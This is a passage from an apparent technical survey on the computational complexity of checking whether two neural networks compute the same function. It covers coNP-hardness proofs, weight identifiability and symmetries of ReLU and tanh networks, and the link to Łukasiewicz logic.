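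Stargalla and colleagues prove that equivalence can be decided in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, where the algorithm from the previous section finds the bends that survive in the difference network. They also prove that the problem is coNP-complete for every fixed number of hidden layers from two upward. This means that it is as hard as any problem in coNP and has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

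Their proof starts from propositional satisfiability (SAT), the standard NP-complete problem. A SAT formula is an "and" of clauses, and each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause that contains the variables in a set P and the negations of the variables in a set N, one neuron computes the penalty

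q(x) = max(0, 1 − Σⱼ∈P xⱼ − Σⱼ∈N (1 − xⱼ)).

If all inputs are 0 or 1, each clause's penalty is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false, so the penalties sum to the number of false clauses.

But the network also accepts fractions. The formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or not y)

is unsatisfiable, since each of the four assignments makes one clause false. Its penalties add up to |x − y| + |x + y − 1|, which is zero at x = y = ½. The construction therefore needs a gadget that penalises fractions. For each variable, four neurons compute

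τ(x) = 2·max(0, x − ½) − 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which is minus the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let T(x) be the sum of τ(xⱼ) over all n variables, set δ = 1/(n + 1), and let

h(x) = δ + T(x) − (sum of all penalties).

If an assignment satisfies the formula, then T and the penalties are zero there, and h = δ. Now suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. If some coordinate is at least δ away from both 0 and 1, then T ≤ −δ, so h ≤ 0. Otherwise every coordinate is within δ of 0 or 1, and the nearest assignment makes some clause false. The penalty for that clause is 1 at that assignment. Moving each of at most n coordinates by at most δ lowers the penalty by at most nδ, so it is at least 1 − nδ = δ, and again h ≤ 0.

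So h is positive somewhere exactly when the formula is satisfiable. One more ReLU gives the network max(0, h), which is the zero function exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For a formula with m clauses, this network has 4n + m neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, and all its weights are 0, ±1 or ±2. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether such a network is equivalent to the zero network would solve SAT quickly. The proof extends to networks with more hidden layers by adding layers that pass the output through unchanged.

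In the four-clause example δ is ⅓, and at x = y = ½ the gadget contributes −1, so the output is zero. Dropping the clause "x or not y" makes the formula satisfiable by x = 0, y = 1, and the network then outputs ⅓ at that point. (Stargalla and colleagues print the three remaining clauses as an example of an unsatisfiable formula. This is a slip, but it does not affect the proof.)

If h is computed by a network with one hidden layer, it is easy to decide whether h is nonzero anywhere but hard to decide whether it is positive anywhere. A second hidden layer makes it possible to compute max(0, h), which is nonzero exactly where h is positive, so with two hidden layers it is also hard to decide whether a function is nonzero anywhere.

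### No cheap canonical form

Suppose an algorithm could compute a canonical form for every network with two hidden layers in polynomial time. Given a SAT formula, we could build max(0, h), compute its form, and compare that with the form of the zero network. The comparison would also take polynomial time, because a polynomial-time algorithm can't produce forms of more than polynomial length. This would solve SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

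Unless P = NP, the argument rules out finding short canonical forms quickly, but it does not rule out their existence. One such form is the first equivalent network in a list ordered by description length.

The argument also applies to representations that are not unique, as long as translating a network and checking whether two representations describe the same function both take polynomial time. So unless P = NP, any representation that covers all networks with two hidden layers must require more than polynomial time for at least one of these steps. Region lists, for example, can take more than polynomial time to produce.

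### How much time is unavoidable

Hardness for coNP leaves open whether equivalence takes exponential time or only slightly more than polynomial time. The *exponential time hypothesis*, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, gives a sharper answer. It states that no algorithm solves SAT with n variables and three literals per clause in time 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Under this hypothesis, Stargalla and colleagues prove that for networks with n inputs and any fixed number of hidden layers from two upward, no 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾-time algorithm can count the linear regions or decide whether there are more than K of them. They also rule out running times whose exponent grows more slowly than the square root of the network's length in bits.

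They state these bounds for the four definitions of region that depend only on the function, not for equivalence. But for K = 1 their proof uses the network max(0, h), which either is zero everywhere or has more than one region. Checking whether this network is equivalent to the zero network therefore decides whether it has more than one region, so both bounds also hold for equivalence.

For networks with few inputs, a checker can avoid trying most of the 2ˢ vectors. With d inputs and k hidden layers of w neurons each, the number of regions is at most on the order of wᵏᵈ, and an algorithm can enumerate them without visiting all the empty ones. For two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the bound is on the order of 10⁸, compared with about 1.6·10⁶⁰ vectors. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*,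 show that the exponent must grow with d. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in time ρ(d)·Nᵒ⁽ᵈ⁾ whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere, where N is the network's size in bits and ρ is any function. Applying a ReLU to the output extends this result to equivalence of networks with two hidden layers.

Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Froese and colleagues prove that when the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input. Adding the same outer ReLU shows that equivalence is coNP-hard for deep one-input networks. The hinge representation of such a network can have exponentially many breakpoints, and the hardness result means that no other canonical form can always be computed in polynomial time, unless P = NP.

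### Counting regions with one hidden layer

Counting a network's regions is hard even with one hidden layer, where deciding equivalence is easy. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-hard under all six definitions, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a SAT formula.

The proof uses networks of the form f(x) = Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), where each neuron bends along a different hyperplane through the origin. These hyperplanes cut the space into cells. The proof orients the neurons so that all of them are active in one chosen cell, which ensures that every activation region has full dimension. No two cells have the same affine formula. If two did, that formula would hold on every segment between them because f is convex, but f bends upwards wherever such a segment crosses a hyperplane. Every definition therefore gives one region per cell, and counting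 the cells of such an arrangement is known to be #P-complete.

A special case comes from graphs. Give each edge between vertices i and j a neuron that bends where xᵢ = xⱼ. Each cell then corresponds to a way of directing all the edges without creating a cycle. For a triangle, eight ways of directing the edges exist and two of them are cycles, so the network

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₃) + max(0, x₁ − x₃)

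has six regions. For large graphs no efficient way of counting these orientations is known, although the canonical list of hyperplanes has just one entry per edge. With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, it is NP-hard even to estimate the number of regions to within a factor of 2ⁿ, under the four definitions that depend only on the function.

### Tolerances, classes and restricted inputs

Allowing a tolerance doesn't make equivalence easier to check in the worst case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete, so proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete.

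The reduction starts from the basic verification problem for a single network R, which is to decide whether some input x satisfies given linear constraints on x and R(x). It builds a second network that outputs R(x) + d*(x), where d*(x) measures how well x satisfies the constraints. For each constraint c·z ≤ b, a neuron computes max(0, c·z − b + ε), which exceeds ε exactly when z violates the constraint. A pyramid of ReLUs then computes the largest of these values, M(x), and the network sets d*(x) = max(0, 2ε − M(x)). If x satisfies every constraint, then M(x) ≤ ε and d*(x) ≥ ε, so the two networks differ by at least ε. If x violates a constraint, they differ by less than ε. For example, with the constraints 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the networks differ by 0.2 at x = 0.5 and agree at x = 0.7.

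The 2021 proof of membership in NP had a gap. It used the violating input as the certificate without bounding how many digits that input needs. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber and colleagues close the gap by using an activation pattern as the certificate and finding the input with a linear program. They also prove that top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, using two classifiers. The first has the scores y + 1 and y − 1, so it always chooses class 1. The second has the scores e and −e, where e is the largest amount by which any constraint fails. It chooses class 2, and so disagrees with the first, exactly when e is negative, that is, when the input satisfies every constraint strictly.

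These constructions need many layers to compute the maximum, but the function h from the SAT proof shows that one hidden layer is enough. If ties go to the second class, a classifier with scores h(x) and 0 agrees everywhere with a classifier with scores −1 and 0 exactly when h is never positive. For ε-equivalence, the two functions to compare are h + n + m and the zero function on the unit cube, with tolerance n + m + δ. Since h + n + m is never negative there, a violation is an input with h(x) ≥ δ, and such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

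Restricting the inputs can also make exact equality hard. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether a network outputs 0 on all binary inputs is NP-hard even with three hidden neurons. The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. To see how three neurons can be enough, let t be the sum of the numbers that the input selects and let g be half the total. If g is a whole number, then

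max(0, t − g + 1) − 2·max(0, t − g) + max(0, t − g − 1)

is 1 when t = g and 0 for every other whole number t. The network is therefore zero on all binary inputs exactly when no equal split exists.

With one hidden layer, exact equality on the whole input space is thus the exception:

| Question | One hidden layer | Any fixed number from two upward |
|---|---|---|
| Same function on the whole input space? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
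| Same function on all binary inputs? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| ε-equivalent on a cube? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Top-1 equivalent? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

### Trained networks

Worst-case hardness means that no algorithm is fast on every pair of networks, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to compare the networks engineers care about. The SAT networks are also unusual because they can differ from zero in only a tiny region. With 20 variables and one satisfying assignment, max(0, h) is nonzero only inside a cube with side 2/21, whose volume is less than 10⁻²⁰, so random tests will almost never find the difference. Two separately trained networks usually differ at almost any input, so a single evaluation is usually enough to show that they are not equivalent, while proving that two networks agree takes much more computation.

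Even then, the check often takes far less computation than in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues point to evidence that trained networks have fewer regions than their size allows, and Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues observe something similar about the number of cases that solvers have to distinguish. They report that an earlier solver could compare two small digit classifiers with 84 ReLUs in total, which give about 1.9·10²⁵ vectors to consider. That comparison covered only small neighbourhoods of given images, where many neurons cannot change sign.

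A more theoretical result concerns *generic* weights, which exclude accidental alignments and cancellations. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any network generic. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a polynomial-time equivalence test for generic networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck, which restricts the layer widths. The SAT networks are not generic, because the gadget places two neurons on the same hyperplane for every variable. But genericity alone is not enough, because the problem becomes coNP-hard again if either condition is dropped. The result may be of limited use for compressed networks, because pruning sets weights to exactly zero and quantization makes many weights equal, and both can produce the coincidences that genericity excludes.

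### Finite precision

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. On a computer, each input has finitely many possible values, so equivalence is decidable for any activation function by trying every combination of inputs. This is rarely practical, since ten eight-bit inputs already have about 1.2·10²⁴ combinations.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a formula about bit vectors. PSPACE contains all problems solvable with polynomial memory, probably including many that are harder than those in NP. Checking whether two quantized networks are equal is less demanding and remains in coNP, because any input on which they differ is a short certificate that they are unequal, which anyone can check by running both networks.

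Two networks that compute the same function over the real numbers can still give different outputs on a computer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10⁹ − 1 rounds to 10⁹, because representable numbers near 10⁹ are 64 apart. At x = 10⁹ the network S therefore outputs 10⁹ − 10⁹ = 0, while D outputs the correct value, 1.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Networks with smooth activations have no linear regions, so the procedure based on linear programs does not apply to them. The *sigmoid* function is exp(t)/(exp(t) + 1), and tanh is a similar combination of exponentials. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves addition, multiplication, order and exp, and in 2023 Isac and colleagues described the question as open since the 1950s.

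They prove that this question has the same answer as another one: can an algorithm always decide verification queries for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation, NLReLU(t) = ln(max(0, t) + 1)? One direction is simple. To express y = sigmoid(t) with exponentials, write (exp(t) + 1)·y = exp(t). For the other direction, they recover the logarithm from the activations. For 0 < x < 1,

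sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

Logarithms then give multiplication, since ln a + ln b = ln(ab), and a restricted exponential function that is enough for the full problem. This reduction from Tarski's problem to verification needs NLReLU. For networks that use only the common activations, an algorithm for Tarski's problem would still decide verification, but the converse has not been established.

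Equivalence is one of these verification queries, since one can look for an input at which two networks' outputs differ. *Verisig* (2018) shows that the question of which outputs a sigmoid network can reach is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. For networks with one hidden layer, it is decidable without the conjecture, under mild assumptions on the weights. Allowing a tolerance helps much more for these networks than for ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that approximate reachability is NP-complete for all activations whose slope is bounded, including sigmoid and tanh. Checking whether two tanh networks compute exactly the same function often does not require general verification, because the function largely determines the weights.

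## When the function determines the weights

A network's weights could serve as its canonical form if the function determined them. It never fully determines them, because every ReLU network has two kinds of *symmetry*, changes of weights that leave the function unchanged. We can reorder the neurons of a hidden layer, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. We can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any λ > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by λ, because max(0, λt) = λ·max(0, t). Weights are *identifiable* if every network of the same architecture that computes the same function has the same weights up to reordering and rescaling.

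### Normalising and sorting

To remove both freedoms, go through the hidden layers in order, starting at the input. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* sets out the rescaling step: divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its weight vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same length. The output layer stays as it is, since no later layer could compensate for a change there. Then sort the neurons of each layer by their first incoming weight, breaking ties by the next one. (A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero outputs a constant, which can move into the biases of the next layer.)

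Take two networks with two neurons each:

f(x, y) = 2·max(0, 3x + 4y − 5) + ½·max(0, −2y + 6),

g(x, y) = 0.1·max(0, −10y + 30) + 20·max(0, 0.3x + 0.4y − 0.5).

The weight vectors in f have lengths 5 and 2, and those in g have lengths 10 and ½. After rescaling and sorting, both networks give the same list:

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 3 | 1 |
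| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 10 |

Two networks with identical lists compute the same function, but networks with different lists are guaranteed to compute different functions only if at least one of them is identifiable. The form is therefore canonical on the identifiable networks of an architecture and only a normal form elsewhere.

### Networks with tanh neurons

Mathematicians first settled the question for smooth activations. We cannot rescale a tanh neuron without changing the function, but because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), we can flip the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. A layer of ten neurons therefore has 2¹⁰·10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent arrangements. We can select one by flipping signs so that each neuron's first nonzero incoming weight is positive, then sorting the neurons.

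With one hidden layer, any further freedom comes from redundant neurons. Grillo and Montúfar trace this insight to Sussmann, who in 1992 gave conditions under which a minimal network with sigmoidal activations has unique weights. For tanh, the uniqueness follows from the function's poles, the points in the complex plane where it becomes infinite. If w > 0, the poles of a·tanh(wx + b) nearest the real axis are at x = −b/w ± πi/(2w), and the strength of each (its residue) is a/w. In a sum of such neurons, the one with the largest w has the nearest poles, and another neuron could cancel them only if it had the same w and b. The function therefore determines w, b and a for this neuron. Subtracting the neuron and repeating the argument recovers the rest. With several inputs, restricting the function to a line in general position gives the same conclusion.

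A one-hidden-layer tanh network is *reducible* if it has a neuron with zero outgoing weights, a neuron with zero incoming weights, or two neurons whose incoming weights and biases agree up to a common sign. An algorithm can remove all three redundancies. It turns constant neurons into part of the output bias, flips the others to the standard sign, adds up the outgoing weights of neurons that now coincide, and deletes any neuron whose total is zero. For example,

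2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(−x − 1) + 4·tanh(0·x + 2) = −tanh(x + 1) + 4·tanh(2).

The argument about poles shows that two such networks compute the same function exactly when their sorted, reduced lists agree and their constants are equal. If all weights are rational, a program can decide this in polynomial time, even though no algorithm is known for every question about tanh networks. Constants such as tanh(2) are irrational, so the program should compare their coefficients rather than evaluate them. This works because the values tanh(b) for different positive rational b, together with 1, are linearly independent over the rationals.

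For deeper tanh networks, Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which the function determines the architecture, and the weights up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. If two networks satisfy these conditions, a checker only has to put their signs and neuron order into a standard form and compare the weights. If their depths differ, they compute different functions, so there is no need to compare weights. Networks that don't satisfy the conditions may still compute the same function even if their weights differ in standard form.

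Vlačić and Bölcskei extended the theory to other activations in 2021. They start from *affine symmetries*, identities in which shifted and scaled copies of the activation sum to a constant, such as tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0. According to Grillo and Montúfar's summary, these identities generate all equivalences between networks unless nontrivial networks compute the zero function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues report that Vlačić and Bölcskei indicate that ReLU requires non-affine symmetries as well.

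### One hidden ReLU layer

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, finds all the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The first step is again to remove redundant neurons: delete those with outgoing weight zero, move constants into the output bias, and merge neurons whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other. Ramakrishnan then rescales so that every outgoing weight is 1 or −1, instead of giving the incoming weights unit length, and sorts. For example,

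2·max(0, 4x + 4y + 4z) + 3·max(0, x + y + z) − max(0, 5x + 2y + z)

becomes

max(0, 11x + 11y + 11z) − max(0, 5x + 2y + z).

(The program printed in the paper would give 5.5 instead of 11 here, because it omits the first neuron's outgoing weight when merging. The slip does not affect the theorems.)

Only one other source of symmetry remains, the identity max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. Suppose a neuron with outgoing weight a receives z = w·x + b. Replacing max(0, z) by max(0, −z) changes the network's output by −a·z. Doing this for a set of neurons changes the output by −Σ aᵢzᵢ, which the output bias can absorb exactly when Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0. Ramakrishnan gives this pair:

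max(0, x + y − 2) + max(0, −x − 1) + max(0, −y − 1) − 6,

max(0, −x − y + 2) + max(0, x + 1) + max(0, y + 1) − 10.

The incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero, so the two networks compute the same function. Their normalised lists differ, and no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. The pair is also a counterexample to a 2023 lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, which implied that such networks have only the two standard symmetries.

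Such coincidences are rare among real-valued weights. Ramakrishnan proves that a one-hidden-layer network is identifiable unless its weights satisfy one of finitely many polynomial equations, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution do so with probability zero. Coincidences are more common among quantized weights, because sums of small integers are often exactly zero. For one hidden layer, the list of hyperplanes with a fixed orientation is the better canonical form, because it also covers the exceptional networks. In the example, both networks give the lines x + y = 2, x = −1 and y = −1, each with a positive bend, and the affine part −x − y − 8.

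### Reading weights from bends

The bends also reveal the weights of deeper networks. A later neuron switches on or off along a surface called a *bent hyperplane*, which changes direction where it crosses the surfaces of earlier neurons. Where two surfaces cross, the one that continues straight belongs to the earlier layer.

How sharply the later surface turns gives the weight between the two neurons. Suppose the first layer computes max(0, x) and max(0, y), and a second-layer neuron receives

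z = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, y) − 2.

The neuron switches where z = 0. This curve runs up the line x = 2 to the point (2, 0), turns and runs straight to (0, 1), then turns again and follows y = 1 to the left. Suppose we know only the curve and the two axes. On the middle piece, the gradient of z is proportional to (1, 2), and we can take it to be (1, 2) because the scale is arbitrary. Below the x-axis, the curve is vertical, so the gradient must point along (1, 0). Crossing the x-axis can change the gradient only in the direction (0, 1), so it changes from (1, 2) to (1, 0), and the weight on max(0, y) is 2. The same reasoning at the y-axis gives weight 1 on max(0, x), and the position of the curve gives the bias −2.

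In 2020, Rolnick and Kording turned this idea into a method that reconstructs a network layer by layer. The method requires that the surfaces of every pair of neurons in adjacent layers cross, and that every bend inside the network be visible in the output. As Grillo and Montúfar state the theorem, the function then determines every hidden layer except the last, up to reordering and rescaling. In the last hidden layer, each neuron's orientation remains uncertain, and Ramakrishnan's pair shows that this ambiguity does occur.

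The theorem compares only networks that satisfy both conditions, so it leaves open whether some other network computes the same function. In the same year, Phuong and Lampert proved a stronger kind of uniqueness for architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons. Each of these architectures has an open set of weights that are unique among all generic weights.

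### Identifiable weights in most architectures

Grillo and Montúfar drop the restriction on widths and allow comparison with any network of the same architecture, not only generic ones. They prove that whenever the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, the architecture has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights. Any network of that architecture that computes the same function as one with weights in this set differs from it only by reordering and rescaling.

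The proof starts with a network that satisfies the two conditions for reconstruction. Within each layer, the neurons switch along nearly parallel hyperplanes that cut a chosen polytope into slabs. At every point of the polytope, at least one neuron in the layer is on, so no layer erases the bends that earlier layers produce. The surfaces where the next layer's neurons switch run across all the slabs, so they cross every such surface of the previous layer. Small changes to the weights preserve these properties, so they hold on an open set of weights.

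The next step is to rule out other generic networks that compute the same function. Such a network has the same visible bends, and the crossings show which bend comes from the earlier layer, so the network must also satisfy the reconstruction conditions. Genericity also excludes the cancellations that would let a neuron in the last hidden layer change orientation. Finally, the non-generic weights have lower dimension than the whole weight space, so the functions they produce cannot fill an open set. Excluding the weights that compute those functions still leaves an open set of identifiable weights.

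Without genericity, the crossings can mislead. The function min(0, max(y − x + 1, −y)) bends along three rays from the point (1, 0), and Grillo and Montúfar give three networks for it, each producing a different ray in the first layer. Two of them are

−max(0, max(0, x) − max(0, y) − 1) + max(0, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, y) − 1),

−max(0, max(0, y + 1) − max(0, −x + 2y + 1) − 1).

Even the number of hidden neurons differs, four in the first and three in the second.

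Similarly, for an open set of weights in each of these architectures, no generic network with fewer hidden layers, however wide, computes the same function.

The condition on widths excludes the clipping network D(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)), which has one neuron per layer. With different weights, the same architecture can also compute this function as 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)). The inner neuron produces the bend at x = 1 in D and the bend at x = 0 in the other network. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with a layer of width one have no identifiable weights.

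### Functional dimension

The theorem also determines how many degrees of freedom the functions of an architecture have. This number, the *functional dimension*, is the largest number of independent directions in which small changes to the weights and biases can change the function. The derivatives of the network's outputs at finitely many inputs, taken with respect to all the weights and biases, form a matrix, and the functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix can have over all choices of inputs and weights.

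Rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden neuron, while reordering removes none, because a layer's neurons can be ordered in only finitely many ways. Grillo and Montúfar prove that no other degrees of freedom are lost when the input and hidden widths are at least two, so the functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs has 89,610 weights and biases and 200 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 89,410.

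This is the maximum over the weight space, and some weights give a much smaller value. If every neuron in one hidden layer of the classifier stays well below its threshold on all inputs, the network is constant. Small changes to the weights then affect the function only through the ten output biases.

### Hidden symmetries

A *hidden symmetry* is any change of weights beyond reordering and rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. Consider

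F(x, y) = max(0, max(0, x) − max(0, y) − 1).

For every t ≥ −1, the network

max(0, max(0, x + t) − max(0, y) − (1 + t))

computes the same function. Its output can be positive only if x > 1. There the inner neuron is on, so it adds t and the second-layer bias takes t away again. The first neuron switches on the line x = −t, which we can move anywhere to the left of x = 1, because the second-layer neuron is off around it and hides the bend. The normalised list changes with t, so F has infinitely many lists. Moving the line as far to the right as possible, to x = 1, selects one of them: max(0, max(0, x − 1) − max(0, y)).

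F has another symmetry, which also changes the direction of that line:

F(x, y) = max(0, max(0, x − y) − max(0, −y) − 1).

The first neuron now switches at the line x = y. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that this kind of change is possible only when the second layer has exactly one neuron. With two or more, a hidden hyperplane can shift but not rotate.

Every neuron of F is necessary. Removing either first-layer neuron would make the output depend on only one combination of x and y, and removing the second-layer neuron would make it constant. Having no removable neuron is enough for uniqueness in a one-hidden-layer tanh network, but not in ReLU networks. In ReLU networks with two hidden layers, the exceptions fill open sets of weights, because F's hidden bend still does not appear in the output when the weights change slightly.

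Gegenfurtner and colleagues classify all generic networks with two hidden layers whose first layer has at least two neurons and no more neurons than there are inputs. Hidden symmetries depend only on the signs of the second layer's incoming weights and biases. A network is non-identifiable exactly when one of the following holds:

- some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never on;
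- some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on;
- all second-layer neurons have a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron and negative weights and biases otherwise, as in F.

An always-on neuron prevents the function from determining the weights, because we can raise its bias and adjust the output biases to compensate. The polynomial-time equivalence test for these networks is based on the classification. If the signs show no hidden symmetry, the test only has to normalise, sort and compare the two networks. If the signs do show one, the test has to check whether one network's weights belong to the explicit family of weights that compute the other's function.

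With a third hidden layer, checking each pair of consecutive layers is no longer enough to show that the whole network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which every such pair is identifiable but the whole network is not.

Grillo and Montúfar prove more generally that being minimal does not imply being identifiable. Their theorem covers architectures with at least two hidden layers, all widths at least two and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Each has an open set of non-identifiable weights whose functions no network with fewer neurons in its layers can compute. The construction puts two always-on neurons in the last hidden layer. If they receive z₁ and z₂ and have outgoing weights v₁ and v₂, then

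v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ = v₁(z₁ + 0.1·z₂) + (v₂ − 0.1·v₁)z₂,

so we can mix the two neurons and adjust the outgoing weights.

Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions to show that no neuron is removable. For widths 3, 3, 4, 3, the functional dimension is 36. The always-on pair lowers it by two through mixing and by two more because each neuron's bias can move into the output biases. The resulting family has dimension 32, but removing any hidden neuron leaves at most 30, so most functions in the family need the full network. Grillo and Montúfar count only the two dimensions lost through mixing, but the formula of Gegenfurtner and colleagues for always-on neurons gives a loss of four. With the corrected count, the two dimensions being compared are equal for the narrowest architectures, widths 2, 2, 4, 2. Using a single always-on neuron avoids this tie because it lowers the dimension by only one.

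### From open sets to trained networks

An open set of identifiable weights contains a small ball, but it may be a tiny part of the weight space. The theorem for general architectures therefore does not mean that almost all deep ReLU networks are identifiable. That is often false, because the same architecture can also have an open set of non-identifiable weights. Grillo and Montúfar leave open the question of how large the two sets are relative to each other.

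For the two-hidden-layer networks in the classification, we can calculate it. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give upper and lower bounds for weights drawn uniformly from a ball around zero. All signs are then independent and equally likely, so counting sign patterns gives the exact share. With n₁ neurons in the first hidden layer and n₂ in the second, it is

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^n₂ − n₁·2^(−(n₁ + 1)n₂).

| n₁ | n₂ | Identifiable share |
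|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 53.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 90.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37.6% |

A wide second layer lowers the share of identifiable networks because each additional neuron could be always on or always off, but a wide first layer makes this very unlikely. With 100 neurons in each layer, practically all randomly weighted networks of this kind are identifiable.

Training does not draw weights at random, so these percentages do not carry over to trained networks. The theorems also assume that the function is known on the whole input space. On a bounded domain, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, more neurons may be always on or always off, and each of them allows more choices of weights that give the same function. Grillo and Montúfar leave open whether finitely many input–output pairs can identify the weights.

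### Matching neurons by where they are on

Sorting can mismatch neurons when two networks are similar but not equal. If two neurons have first weights 0.600 and 0.601, a small change can reverse their order, and comparing the sorted lists then pairs each neuron with the wrong one. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* proposes matching neurons by their *activation regions*, the sets of inputs that turn them on.

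The method runs both networks on a sample of inputs and records which inputs turn each neuron on. Of the inputs that turn on at least one of two neurons, the fraction that turn on only one is the distance between them. A standard assignment algorithm then pairs the neurons of the two layers to minimise the total distance. The distance between the layers is the average over these pairs, and it ranges from 0, when paired neurons are on for exactly the same sampled inputs, to 1, when they are never on together. For large layers, a hashing technique saves time by estimating the distances from short summaries of the records.

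The test in the paper used two networks with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons each, trained separately to recognise points inside an ellipse. Both reached about 99 percent accuracy. On 16,000 sample points, the average distance between their hidden layers was 0.170 with hashing and 0.156 without. With hashing, the distances for individual pairs ranged from 0.004 to 0.83.

The paper presents 0.170 as fairly high similarity, but one pair of networks is weak evidence. The experiment has no baseline, such as the distance between two untrained layers or between networks trained on different tasks. With 32 half-planes in each layer, the assignment algorithm would probably find some close pairs even between unrelated networks.

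The measure cannot replace an equivalence check either, because it ignores outgoing weights. The networks max(0, x) and −max(0, x) have distance 0 but different functions. Ramakrishnan's two networks compute the same function but have a positive distance, because corresponding neurons are active on opposite sides of the same lines. According to the paper, the result also depends on how well the sample covers the input space, and the measure ignores unmatched neurons when the layers differ in width. Adding neurons can therefore change the function completely without changing the measured distance.

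## Rewriting networks as formulas of many-valued logic

The classification of hidden symmetries covers generic networks with two hidden layers. Zhang and Bölcskei treat networks of any depth, generic or not, by translating them into logical formulas. Two networks compute the same function exactly when one network's formula can be rewritten into the other's using a fixed list of axioms. This approach follows Shannon's 1938 work, which reduced the simplification of switching circuits to Boolean algebra.

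### Truth values between 0 and 1

Łukasiewicz logic, which Jan Łukasiewicz introduced in 1930, generalises Boolean logic by allowing every truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

¬x = 1 − x,

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y),

x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1).

If x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". For other values, some familiar laws fail. For example, x ⊕ x is min(1, 2x) rather than x. ⊙ also does not distribute over ⊕. If x = y = z = ½, then x ⊙ (y ⊕ z) = ½, but (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (x ⊙ z) = 0.

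Evaluating a formula at every input gives its *truth function*, the counterpart of a truth table. For example, the formula (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y has the truth function max(x, y), because x ⊙ ¬y = max(0, x − y).

McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function from the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] is the truth function of some formula of Łukasiewicz logic exactly when it is continuous and piecewise linear with integer coefficients. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) traces the link between the logic and neural networks to this theorem.

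These are also exactly the functions from the cube to [0, 1] that ReLU networks with integer weights and biases compute. Each operation is a small network: ¬x is affine, x ⊙ y is a single ReLU, and x ⊕ y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). Composing these networks gives a network for any formula. Conversely, a network with integer weights and biases uses only addition, multiplication by integers and ReLUs, so every affine piece of its function has integer coefficients. If its outputs on the cube stay between 0 and 1, then by McNaughton's theorem some formula represents the function.

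Both restrictions matter. A formula takes the value 0 or 1 whenever its inputs are all 0 or 1, so no formula is constantly ½. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) proves that the logic cannot express any rational constant strictly between 0 and 1, an unclipped sum, or an unbounded ReLU.

### One formula per neuron

McNaughton's theorem guarantees that a formula exists, but constructing it from the linear pieces would require listing them first. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by working through the network neuron by neuron.

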